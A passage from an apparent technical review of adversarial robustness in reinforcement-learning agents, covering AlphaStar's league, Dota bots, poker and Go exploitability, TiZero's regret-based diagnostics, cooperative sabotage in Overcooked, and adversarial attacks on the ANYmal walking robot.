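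## StarCraft, Dota and poker: training against many opponents

After nine rounds of repair failed to secure KataGo, Tseng and colleagues proposed training against many different opponents. DeepMind had already tried this on a large scale with AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar trained in a league where most agents existed only to find weaknesses in the others.

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player commands one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with different units. Players see only what is near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is preparing. Every strategy has counter-strategies, and the results are often non-transitive, meaning that strategy A can beat B and B can beat C, but A still loses to C.

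AlphaStar's networks first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and later training penalized them for drifting far from human play (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). In a simplified test, an agent trained without human games reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used them and 603 for the game's built-in "elite" program. An agent that explores at random is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to build an air force and use it well.

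### How the league works

The league had 12 learning agents: three main agents (one per race), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. The system periodically added a frozen copy of each agent to the league as a new player. After 44 days, the league had almost 900 players.

The main agents are trained to beat all opponents. They play 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against saved players of every kind. The other 15% are against earlier main agents they can no longer beat and against past main exploiters.

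The system doesn't pick saved players evenly. The chance that agent A meets saved player B is

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum covers every candidate C. Main agents normally use f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favors the opponents that beat them most often. Exploiters facing much stronger opponents use f(x) = x(1 − x), which favors opponents near their own level. The table shows the effect on an agent with three possible opponents, taking p = 2.

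| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Even choice | Hardest first, (1 − x)² | Closest match, x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

If each of 900 players were equally likely to be chosen as the opponent, an agent would meet any one of them about once in 900 games. It could lose every time to a player with a rare trick, and its average result would barely change. The weighted choice makes the agent face that player more often until it learns to win.

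A main exploiter trains only to beat the main agents. If it wins less than 20% of its games against them, it spends half its time playing their earlier versions. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the system saves a copy and resets the exploiter to the network that imitates people. It then starts looking for another weakness. League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league. Each time the system saves a copy of a league exploiter, there is a 25% chance that it also resets the exploiter. Exploiters don't have to be good all-round players, so they can specialize in a single strategy.

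### The league compared with plain self-play

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this design in shorter runs with one race on one map. They first compared ways of choosing opponents, without any exploiters. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Rating | Worst result against a past version |
|---|---|---|
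| Current agent only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players, chosen evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| All past players, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest first | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the one trained with the mixture, but the agent forgot how to beat some of its predecessors, and its rating barely reflected this.

Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The researchers also measured how exploitable each league was by its expected result when it and a rival league both play their best mixture of agents. This result rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

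In the full league's games between Protoss players, about three million trios that included at least one exploiter formed a cycle, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. So even in StarCraft, players that try to win in general form a fairly clear ranking, unlike players that look for weaknesses. KataGo's losses to a weak adversary fit this pattern.

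The league clearly made the agents harder to exploit with the strategies its members discovered. But the test opponents also came from DeepMind's training runs, so the comparison can't show how the agents would handle a strategy that none of those runs produced.

### Cannon rushes and fading exploiters

AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft's public server, where its rating placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. The final version won 61 of 90 games. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play, because opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and couldn't study it.

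A few of them still beat it with unusual tactics. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu et al., 2023) points to published games in which strong players easily won with a cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base. AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it responded too late. Players have long known this tactic, but 44 days of league training had not prepared AlphaStar for it.

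Vinyals and colleagues found that the main exploiters did worse as training went on, and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang, Wu and colleagues saw the same decline when they rebuilt the league, but concluded that the exploiters had lost the ability to find weaknesses the main agents still had.

Their experiment supports the second explanation. They assigned some exploiters a particular sequence of buildings and units to pursue, either one that worked well for the main agent or one it had hardly learned to carry out. These exploiters remained competitive with the main agent throughout the ten days of training in the comparison. The new main agent also learned to predict the opponent's strategy and received a reward for useful scouting. Its lowest win rate against any saved player from either league was 44%, compared with 1% for the rebuilt AlphaStar. The experiment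 changed several things at once, but whether an exploiter fails evidently depends as much on the exploiter as on its target.

After the new agent had trained for 50 days, three professionals each played it 20 times and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. It won 32 of the 60 games. Its win rate against each professional started high and fell as they learned more about it, ending at 50% against two and 60% against the third. The researchers conclude that nobody found a strategy that consistently beat it. This was a harder test than AlphaStar faced, but 20 games per player is a small sample, and the trend favored the professionals when the games stopped.

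### The public against OpenAI's Dota agents

OpenAI let the public look for weaknesses in two agents for Dota 2, a game in which each player controls a hero. The first played a one-on-one version in which a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower. It learned through self-play and beat the professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin on stage in August 2017.

OpenAI then let people at the tournament play the agent in more than 1,000 games. By OpenAI's account, some won by repeatedly luring the agent's computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, into chasing them. Several dozen creeps would follow the player around the map, and the agent's undefended tower eventually fell. Others bought two cheap items that made their hero faster at the start, which let them get an early kill and build on it. A few very skilled players won the opening fight. Before the event, the professional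 player Pajkatt had also won a game with an item the agent hadn't trained with, and OpenAI responded by adding that item to the training.

Creep-luring is an adversarial policy that people discovered without a computer's help. An agent playing a copy of itself had little incentive to try it.

OpenAI Five, the later agent, controlled a full team of five heroes. It played about 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past ones. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in both games of a match. OpenAI then let anyone play against it for a few days. It won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 different teams.

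No trick spread among the players as widely as creep-luring had. OpenAI Five may have been more robust, but each team played only 2.3 games on average, which left little time to test ideas. Vinyals and colleagues also point out that it played with simplified rules and a restricted choice of heroes, which ruled out many attacks. KataGo also had an excellent public record until someone trained an adversary against it.

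### Estimating exploitability in large games

In games too large to solve, researchers estimate exploitability by training an approximate best response and measuring how much it wins.

Hidden information makes this harder, because the attacker has to infer what the victim holds. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, suppose each player has put one chip in the pot, the attacker holds the queen, and the victim bets one chip. The victim always bets with a king and bets half the time with a jack, so the chance that it is bluffing is 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or one in three. Calling wins three chips against a jack and loses one against a king, so it gains an average of 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 of a chip over folding. The attacker should call, but it can work this out only if it knows how often the victim bluffs.

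Local best response, an earlier method for full-scale poker, makes this inference and then searches a few moves ahead, using a simple rule to judge the resulting positions. In 2016 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling used it to show that leading poker programs were far from equilibrium. But it depends on poker knowledge, and its results are sensitive to the researcher's choices. Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rules with a trained network, so their method works in many games. Like the adversaries that beat KataGo, their attacker uses the victim's own policy to predict the victim's replies, and it trains against a victim that searches more deeply as training goes on.

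Their attacker won about 90% of its Go games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, these results put AlphaZero's exploitability at at least 0.80 without search and 0.30 with 800 visits.

Both figures are lower bounds, because a better attack may exist. Against the best possible attack, AlphaZero with 800 visits could lose anywhere from 66% to all of its games. The results therefore don't show whether search made AlphaZero safer or only made the attack harder to learn. For the same reason, an agent with a lower score than another isn't necessarily less exploitable.

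### Pools of strategies

AlphaStar's league is one of several ways to build a varied set of opponents. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds a pool by repeatedly adding a best response. Rock-paper-scissors shows how it works:

1. The pool contains only rock. The best response is paper, which joins the pool.
2. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is always to play paper. The best response is scissors, which joins the pool.
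3. With all three available, the equilibrium is an even mixture. No response gains anything against it, so the process stops.

In a large game, each best response takes a full training run and is only approximate. The process may also need far more strategies than it is practical to train.

*FightLadder* (2024) compared several of these methods in Street Fighter, a two-player fighting game. The agents played the same character on the left or right of the screen. The researchers then froze the best agent from each method and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving.

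| Training method | Steps, left / right (millions) | Best rating, left / right | Exploiter's wins, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | not given | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning together | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Same, with one learning faster | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Average of past opponents | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
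| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league and PSRO produced much stronger players, but an exploiter still beat them about nine times in ten. People also beat the agents fairly consistently by crouching defensively and kicking low at the right moment. However, most of these agents were weaker than the game's built-in opponent, which was rated 1,395 on the left and 1,541 on the right. The experiment shows that a league can fail at a modest scale, but it doesn't show how well AlphaStar's much larger league worked.

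Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave tested population training in 2022 as a defense against adversarial policies. They suspected that retraining had failed to protect the simulated humanoids because the victims met too few kinds of adversary. In two simple environments, they trained victims against populations of opponents. New adversaries needed more training to beat these victims, and larger populations gave more protection. This is encouraging, but the defense did not rule out successful attacks, and the environments were much simpler than the humanoid games.

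### Aiming for an equilibrium

Some methods try to approximate an equilibrium directly. In the Kuhn poker example, the victim could protect itself by betting with a jack a third of the time. A bet would then have a one in four chance of being a bluff, and calling would gain 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0 on average. An attacker who knew this policy perfectly would gain nothing from calling or folding more often. Poker programs such as DeepStack and Libratus apply the same principle on a far larger scale.

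*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) measured how much such caution reduces winnings. Its agent remembers earlier hands and adjusts to the opponent's mistakes. Against weak opponents in Leduc poker, it won about 1.0 big blind (the standard unit of betting) per hand, compared with 0.5 for a similar agent with no such memory and less varied training. It also stayed close to equilibrium results against strong play. The weak opponents followed fixed policies, though, so the tests don't show whether someone could fake a weakness and profit from the agent's response.

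DeepMind's DeepNash uses an equilibrium method to play Stratego, a board game in which players can't see which pieces their opponent has where. During training, it receives a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which reduces the cycling that can occur in ordinary self-play. Once learning settles, the resulting policy becomes the new reference and the process repeats. An idealized two-player version of this method converges to an equilibrium. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked online games against expert players in 2022, but those players weren't adversaries trained specifically to beat it.

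In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to Liar's Poker and measured exploitability during training. In their three-player game, each player holds three digits from 1 to 3 and bids on how many times one digit appears across all hands. The bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid is right and pays each of them one unit if it is wrong. The researchers froze their agent, Solly, at different stages of training and trained an attacker to play against two copies of it.

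The attacker won about 1.0 unit per round, out of a maximum of 2, against a Solly with 10,000 steps of training, but only about 0.25 against versions with five million or more. Self-play therefore made Solly considerably harder to exploit, at least for this attacker, which had a small network and a million steps of training. Making the attacker's network layers four times as wide did not improve its results. In a two-player version of the game, the attacker won 56% of 1,000 hands, slightly more than the 52% that elite human players won in a sample of 100.

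The method's guarantee doesn't extend to three players. Even at an exact equilibrium, a player is protected only if the others also play their equilibrium strategies, and two opponents who cooperate could still exploit that player. The experiment had a single attacker, so it didn't test this.

### A defense with a proof

In the 2023 defense by Liu and colleagues, the victim trains with an attacker that learns much faster than it does. This is one of two forms of such training that come with a guarantee. The other is simpler but needs more computation, because the attacker must find a complete best response before each small improvement by the victim.

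They proved that the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, comes within any chosen margin δ of the lowest achievable value. In the simpler form, the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/δ², so a margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds. The form that needs less computation per round is much slower, because in the proof the victim's learning rate is proportional to δ⁸. A margin ten times smaller therefore makes each of the victim's steps 100 million times smaller.

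The proof assumes that the policy stores separate probabilities for every state, as a lookup table does, and the number of rounds grows with the number of states. This is manageable in Kuhn poker but infeasible in Go. The bound also depends on how often play reaches each state compared with how often games start there. If every game starts from the same position, as in Go, this ratio is infinite for every later position and the theorem gives no guarantee. For the guarantee to hold, training would have to start games from a wide range of positions, somewhat as David Wu did with rings of stones.

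None of these conditions strictly holds in robot sumo, so the proof does not guarantee that the method works there. The evidence that it does comes from experiments with one kind of trained attacker.

### Who has tried hard to break these agents

Among these systems, only Go programs have faced a well-funded outside team working specifically to beat them. Timbers and colleagues also set out to beat AlphaZero, but they were testing an in-house copy. Nobody outside DeepMind or OpenAI can train an adversary against AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, because neither company released its agent.

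Nine of the 12 learning agents in AlphaStar's league were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in other agents, and each had the same hardware as a main agent. But their opponents kept changing, and the main exploiters repeatedly started over. Vinyals and colleagues don't report training a new exploiter against the frozen final agents. Doing so for another 44 days would have used about a twelfth of the league's computation, a smaller share than the 14% of KataGo's training computation that Wang and colleagues used to attack it.

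## Football teams and cooperating partners

The program TiZero controls the ten outfield players of a team in the simulated football game Google Research Football, and the game's own software controls the goalkeepers. Unlike AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, TiZero is available to outside researchers. Lin, Huang and colleagues (*TiZero*, 2023) trained it without human examples for 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics cards. It played against past copies of itself, selected for part of the training by the same hardest-first rule as in AlphaStar's league. In tests alongside other leading football programs, it won 85% of its matches and lost 6.5%.

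Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, looked for TiZero's mistakes without training an opponent. Their method, MADRID, searches for arrangements of the players and the ball from which TiZero plays badly.

### Searching the pitch

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 zones and sorts positions by the zone the ball is in. It judges TiZero against 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple programs that come with the game. For each reference policy, it keeps one position per zone. It begins with random positions and then repeats these steps:

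1. Pick a stored position and the reference policy that goes with it.
2. Move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Let the reference policy play TiZero from the new position, then let TiZero play a copy of itself from the same position. Repeat this four times. Each game stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, about 13 seconds of a five-minute match.
4. Calculate how much better the reference policy did than TiZero on the same side.
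5. Store the new position if its zone is empty or if the difference is larger than for the position already there.

The difference in step 4 is an estimate of TiZero's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best possible player would:

estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is the average result for the first team named, counting +1 if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. Suppose the reference policy and TiZero each play four games on the same side. The reference policy scores in three, TiZero scores in one, and the remaining games have no goals. The estimated regret is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

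### Why a weaker player can prove a mistake

Nobody has a perfect football policy to compare TiZero with, but a perfect policy would do at least as well as any reference policy from any position. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true regret, much as a trained attacker's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. The reference policy only has to do better than TiZero from that one position to reveal a mistake. If a chess beginner spots a checkmate that a grandmaster missed, the grandmaster made a mistake, even though the grandmaster is the better player overall.

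Subtracting TiZero's own result is also important, because almost any player would score from in front of an open goal, so a goal from there isn't evidence against TiZero. Samvelyan (2024) explains in his thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, that regret is low both when a situation is easy and when it is hopeless, because the best player and the tested player then get the same result.

The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time from the positions that MADRID found, and most of the other games had no goal. A nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero in about 90% of these positions. For purely random positions, the estimated regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero usually did better than the reference policies. Later versions of TiZero exposed larger mistakes than earlier ones.

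The regret estimates are probably somewhat too high, because MADRID keeps the highest of many noisy results. Suppose the reference policy and TiZero would each score half the time from a position and never concede. In one test out of 256, the reference policy would score in all four games and TiZero in none, for an estimated regret of 1. If all 5,000 positions in a search were like this, about 20 would get that estimate by chance. Samvelyan and colleagues don't report replaying the stored positions to check their estimates.

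Luck alone can't explain the results, however. The researchers also tried a search that kept the worst position in each zone but generated every new position at random. It had the same chance of lucky results and did about as well as MADRID early on, but fell behind because it didn't build on the positions it had already found.

### TiZero's mistakes

Samvelyan and colleagues describe 11 kinds of mistake. In one, TiZero passes to a teammate who is clearly offside, meaning too close to the opponents' goal when the pass is made, and the other team gets a free kick. The reference policies ran toward the goal instead and scored. TiZero made the pass even though its input marks teammates who may be offside. It didn't reliably follow the offside rule when passing, but it had learned to benefit from the rule in defense, where Lin, Huang and colleagues show it moving its defenders up the pitch in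 a line to catch opponents offside.

TiZero was also bad at finishing chances. It shot from narrow angles, hesitated until the goalkeeper reached the ball, and ignored teammates with a better chance of scoring. Its players always sprint, even while shooting, and they missed easy chances that reference policies converted after slowing down. From some positions, TiZero's players shot into their own goal, while reference policies that started from the same positions often counterattacked and scored.

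In another example, an opponent walked slowly past three of TiZero's defenders and scored. This is the closest of the 11 examples to an adversarial policy, because an opponent could choose to walk in any match. But TiZero is the defending team in both of the games compared to estimate regret, so the estimate shows only that TiZero would have attacked less well from that position. The evidence that its defenders made a mistake comes from watching the game.

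### Whether a strange starting position counts

A real match begins with a kickoff, and an opponent can't place the players wherever it likes, so two competent teams might never reach the positions that MADRID found. Wang and colleagues objected to adding stones to Go positions for a similar reason. Ma and colleagues did not let their attacker change the environment, so it had to beat the opposing team through play alone.

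TiZero had seen some unusual starting positions during training, though. Early on, games began with the players and the ball close to the opponents' goal. Its developers also had all the players act at random for a varying number of steps to vary how games began. TiZero did better than the reference policies from random positions, so the unfamiliarity of a position alone doesn't explain its failures.

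MADRID shows that TiZero is not an expert in every position, in the terms Zhou and Riis used for Nim, but it does not show whether TiZero is a champion from the normal start. The mistakes matter in a match only if something can bring about the positions that cause them. Constant sprinting and poor shooting are general habits that probably hurt TiZero in ordinary matches too, but the own goals may happen only in arrangements that normal play never produces. Researchers could find out by checking how often TiZero's ordinary matches come close to the stored positions, or by training an opponent to steer play toward them. Samvelyan and colleagues did neither, and they left retraining TiZero on the positions to future work.

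The objection is weaker for a robot, which may have to start work among almost any arrangement of objects. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies the same kind of search to models that control robots from images and written instructions. It looks for environments with high failure rates instead of high regret, so it may count impossible tasks as weaknesses unless the search excludes them. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses regret to test self-driving cars. It compares the driving program with a reference program under the same attack, so a scene that is equally hard for both doesn't count against the program being tested.

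Starting positions can also reveal problems between agents that are supposed to cooperate. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes a method in which each agent estimates the future reward from a proposed starting position. The agents share a reward, so their estimates should roughly agree. If one estimate is 100 and another is 20, the position is worth testing.

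In one task, an agent that can't move tells another where to go. A game counted as a failure if its score was among the lowest 5% for random starts. Random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 games, while an evolutionary search combined with the new method found 1,008 in 4,444. The method helped little in some other tasks. A low score doesn't prove that the agents coordinated badly, since some starting positions are harder than others.

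### Partners from another training run

Agents that learn together can come to depend on each other's habits. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random numbers used. They then paired the first agent from one run with the second agent from another and compared the new pair's combined score with that of pairs that had trained together.

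In one of their games, laser tag, two players see only part of a maze and score by hitting each other with a beam. On a small map, pairs that had trained together averaged 30.44 points, while pairs from different runs averaged 20.03, which is 34.2% lower. On the largest map, where the players saw less of their surroundings, the drop was 71.7%. In a game where each player collected apples, it was only 0.3%, presumably because neither player needed to adapt to the other.

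A version of PSRO, the pool-building method from the same paper, cut the loss to 5.5% on the small map and 15.0% on the largest. Laser tag is partly competitive, so these figures don't measure cooperation alone, but they show how much an agent's score can depend on whom it trained with.

Self-play is especially likely to miss this problem when agents share a reward. An agent in a zero-sum game gains by exploiting its opponent's weaknesses, whereas a cooperating agent gains by avoiding situations in which its partner does badly, so neither partner gets much practice in those situations.

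### Adversaries that sabotage the task

In a cooperative game, a partner trained to find such weaknesses by minimizing the victim's score can just ruin the task. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, because the partner loses its own reward as well.

In the game Overcooked, two cooks prepare and serve soup for a shared score. An earlier method trained pairs of agents to work well with each other but badly with members of other pairs. Each pair scored 240 on its own, but mixed pairs scored only 1.25 because agents blocked access to the plates. No cook can serve soup without a plate, so the low score isn't evidence of a flaw in the victim.

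Lauffer and colleagues add the condition that the adversary must be rational, meaning that its behavior is a best response to at least one possible partner. The following game, which resembles one of their examples, shows what this condition rules out. Two people meet in a corridor, and both receive the score in the table.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right | Partner blocks the way |
|---|---|---|---|
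| **Victim keeps left** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Victim keeps right** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the victim always keeps left, an ordinary adversary will block the corridor, and the victim can do nothing about it. A rational adversary can't do this, because blocking is never the best response to anyone. It will keep right instead, which is the best response to someone who keeps right. The victim now scores 0, but it can learn to choose each side half the time, which would average 0.5 whether its rational partner keeps left or right.

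The condition has no effect in a two-player zero-sum game, because the opponent that hurts the victim most also gains the most for itself and so is already playing a best response to the victim. The method therefore extends the attack Gleave and colleagues used on simulated humanoids to games in which players share rewards.

### A cook who expects everyone to move clockwise

Because checking an adversary against every possible partner during training would be impractical, Lauffer and colleagues give it a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary mainly learns to score highly with the manipulator, so it has no incentive to sabotage the task. The manipulator learns to play in ways that teach the adversary habits that clash with the victim's. It does this by calculating how its own behavior will change the adversary's next learning step and how that step will affect the victim's score.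 The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

An Overcooked agent trained through self-play in a small kitchen scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but the adversary had learned to move counterclockwise. Each waited for the other to get out of the way, so they served almost nothing.

Moving counterclockwise is just as sensible as moving clockwise, and the adversary was no more flexible than the victim. The low score is still evidence of a weakness in the victim, because a good cook should be able to work with someone who goes the other way. Agents trained with the new method worked well with a much wider range of partners, which suggests that this flexibility can be learned. However, no one has proved that the training always produces a rational adversary.

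A second version of the attack uses regret to ensure that a good partner could work with the adversary. It trains a third agent alongside the adversary and looks for adversary behavior that lets the third agent do well but makes the victim do badly. Lauffer and colleagues compared the attacks in a game where two agents collect red or green coins and score when their colors match. In this version of the game, the agents couldn't see each other's positions. The table gives the victim's average score.

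| How the victim trained | Score in training | Ordinary adversary | Rational adversary | Rational adversary using regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary using regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The ordinary adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins, so its results don't show which agents are robust. The first rational adversary barely affected the self-play agent, which looked as safe as any other, but the attack that used regret cut its score to 0.16.

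The first rational attack should in principle do at least as much damage as the second, because its objective is to minimize the victim's score, but it evidently missed a weakness. The agent trained against the regret-based adversary held up best, scoring at least 0.84 against both rational attacks, although this is a small game and a better attack might still lower its score.

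## A walking robot toppled by small errors

Robots that learn to walk in simulation usually train without an opponent. They practice on rough ground while the simulator pushes them at random, and they may be unprepared for combinations of disturbances that rarely came up in training. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for such combinations to use against two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg. Each controller is a policy that turns sensor readings into joint movements.

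The simpler controller is blind, meaning that it senses only the robot's own body. The other also senses the height of the ground around the robot. Takahiro Miki and colleagues designed it for places such as caves and snowy mountains, and it rarely fails in the field. The winning team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held in real underground environments. Miki also coauthored the paper on the attack.

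### What the adversary can change

The adversary is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning against a frozen controller, as in other attacks on observations. It receives the same information as the controller and can interfere 50 times a second. Against the competition controller, it has three channels:

| What it changes | Limit | What this represents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed commands | 0.5 m/s in any horizontal direction, 0.5 radians per second for turning | Hazardous instructions from a user |
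| Estimated orientation | 3° of error in roll, pitch and yaw | Errors in the robot's sense of its own tilt and heading |
| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons | Stumbling and slipping |

Shi and colleagues based these limits on field experience. When ANYmal walked across a flat indoor floor, its orientation estimate was sometimes off by almost 3°, and such errors grow on rough or slippery ground. The team did not alter the joint sensor readings because modern joint sensors are almost perfectly accurate.

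Each value can change by only a tenth of its maximum per step, so an orientation error takes at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°. Training also penalizes the adversary for abrupt behavior. Without this penalty, it tended to jump between the two extremes, which real sensor errors don't do.

### Why the adversary's reward targets falls

The adversary loses a point for every step the robot stays up. It also gets smaller rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its joints, so it has something to learn from before it can cause a fall.

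Reversing the controller's own reward would be simpler, but it can teach the adversary to keep the robot staggering instead of toppling it. A walking controller earns points for matching the commanded speed and loses them for faults such as excessive effort. Suppose the adversary can make the robot stagger so badly that the controller loses 1 point per step, and that a fall ends the episode. With 500 steps left, an adversary with the reversed reward gains 500 points if it keeps the robot staggering and nothing if it topples it.

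When Shi and colleagues tried the reversed reward, the adversary made the robot follow commands badly and strain its joints, but didn't make it fall. It also failed to topple the robot when they removed the penalty for each step the robot stayed up. Without some of the smaller rewards, the adversary still succeeded, but training took 650 to 720 rounds instead of 240.

### Pushes from random tests, people and a trained adversary

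In tests of the simpler controller, the simulated robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while forces of up to 100 newtons, about a fifth of its weight, pushed its body along each horizontal axis.

The researchers first ran four standard tests: a constant push, pushes that changed at random every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions at the same rate, and a single shove lasting 0.2 seconds. None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary toppled the robot every time, even though it could push sideways in only one direction.

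A thousand trials without a fall is good evidence that random pushes of this kind topple the robot less than about 0.3% of the time, but not evidence about pushes chosen to make it fall.

The researchers also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to try to topple the simulated robot. Each had five minutes with joysticks that controlled the pushes and could override the sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned adversary toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds on average, even though the researchers had limited it to five changes a second and hidden the joint readings from it to make the contest fairer.

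The contest was still uneven, because the adversary had trained on the task and the volunteers had only five minutes. The result shows that a short manual test is likely to miss this weakness, but it doesn't rule out people learning to exploit it. Unlike Kellin Pelrine in Go, the volunteers had no examples of a successful attack to study, though an attack that takes 1.4 seconds would probably be hard to copy by hand.

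### Toppling the competition controller

For the test on the real ANYmal, the adversary used only commands and orientation errors, because researchers can't accurately reproduce the simulated forces on a physical robot. With errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on flat ground in simulation and in reality. When the researchers scaled the errors down to at most 2°, it stayed upright in both.

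The researchers stopped the real robot just before it hit the ground, to avoid damaging it. They don't report a success rate for the real robot, so the test shows that the attack can work on hardware but not how reliably.

In simulation, an adversary could not topple the robot within the limits by attacking only one channel, but it could by attacking any two. This may be because the robot can compensate for a small error in its sense of tilt while walking steadily, but not while also obeying a sudden command to change direction. On stairs, an adversary first turned the robot toward the edge and then made it fall.

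Like other attacks on observations, this one is more useful as a stress test than as a model of sabotage. Shi and colleagues argue that the risk of such failures in ordinary operation is not negligible, since errors of nearly 3° do occur. But to cause a failure, the errors must also coincide with certain sequences of commands, and the controller's good record in the field suggests that this is rare.

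In simulation, the same kind of attack also toppled a Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, whose controller wasn't trained but plans its steps from a model of the robot's physics. A gap in training may therefore be only part of the explanation for ANYmal's falls.

### Domain randomization and its limits

A simulator never matches the real world exactly, so developers randomly vary the physics, noise and disturbances during training, a technique called domain randomization. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of ways to move policies from simulation to real robots, states that domain randomization can reduce every kind of mismatch between simulation and reality.

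Independent random disturbances rarely form a harmful sequence. Suppose a robot falls only if ten pushes in a row each come from the right one of four directions, which depends on how the robot is moving at the time. If every direction is equally likely, the chance that the next ten pushes are all right is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. At five pushes a second, such a sequence would occur about once every 58 hours of walking. An adversary that has learned the sequence can produce it in two seconds.

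A long training run may well include a few such falls, but one fall in 58 hours hardly changes the average reward, so training does little to teach the controller how to prevent them.

Shi and colleagues trained a controller with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. An adversary with the same maximum force still toppled the robot, though it needed stronger pushes than it did against a controller trained without random pushes.

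Disturbances can also depend on the robot's state without coming from an adversary. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) used neural networks to apply such disturbances to a simulated humanoid's joints. They could mimic motor behavior that varying the simulator's settings can't reproduce. The resulting controller worked on the real TOCABI humanoid without further training.

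### Training with the attack

Shi and colleagues trained the competition controller further in simulation to repair it. The robot had a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary, which could use all three channels, and otherwise faced the usual random disturbances. They kept this chance small because a controller that falls too often in training can become overcautious.

The researchers then trained new adversaries against the repaired controller. These failed even with orientation errors of up to 5°, the most the researchers considered realistic. The real robot also stayed up under the renewed attack while an operator disturbed it further. It kept its footing on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost its balance with the original controller.

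The repair barely affected normal performance. Across four kinds of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 m/s, and the average effort at the joints rose slightly on two terrains and fell on the other two.

New attackers beat every repaired Go program, but this repair held, probably in part because the ANYmal adversary had far fewer new attacks to find. It could change only a few quantities within narrow limits, whereas a Go player can build many kinds of ring. Regaining balance may also take much the same skill whatever upset the robot, so practice against one attack would help against others.

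A repair can fail when training covers only some of the possible attacks. After the simpler controller trained against an adversary that pushed sideways in one direction, a new adversary toppled the robot by pushing in the other. In a separate experiment, the researchers left sideways pushes out of the original training, then ran two rounds of attack and repair. The first adversary pushed the robot to the left and the second pushed it to the right. This approach was manageable with only two sides to cover, and after both repairs the controller was more resistant on each side.

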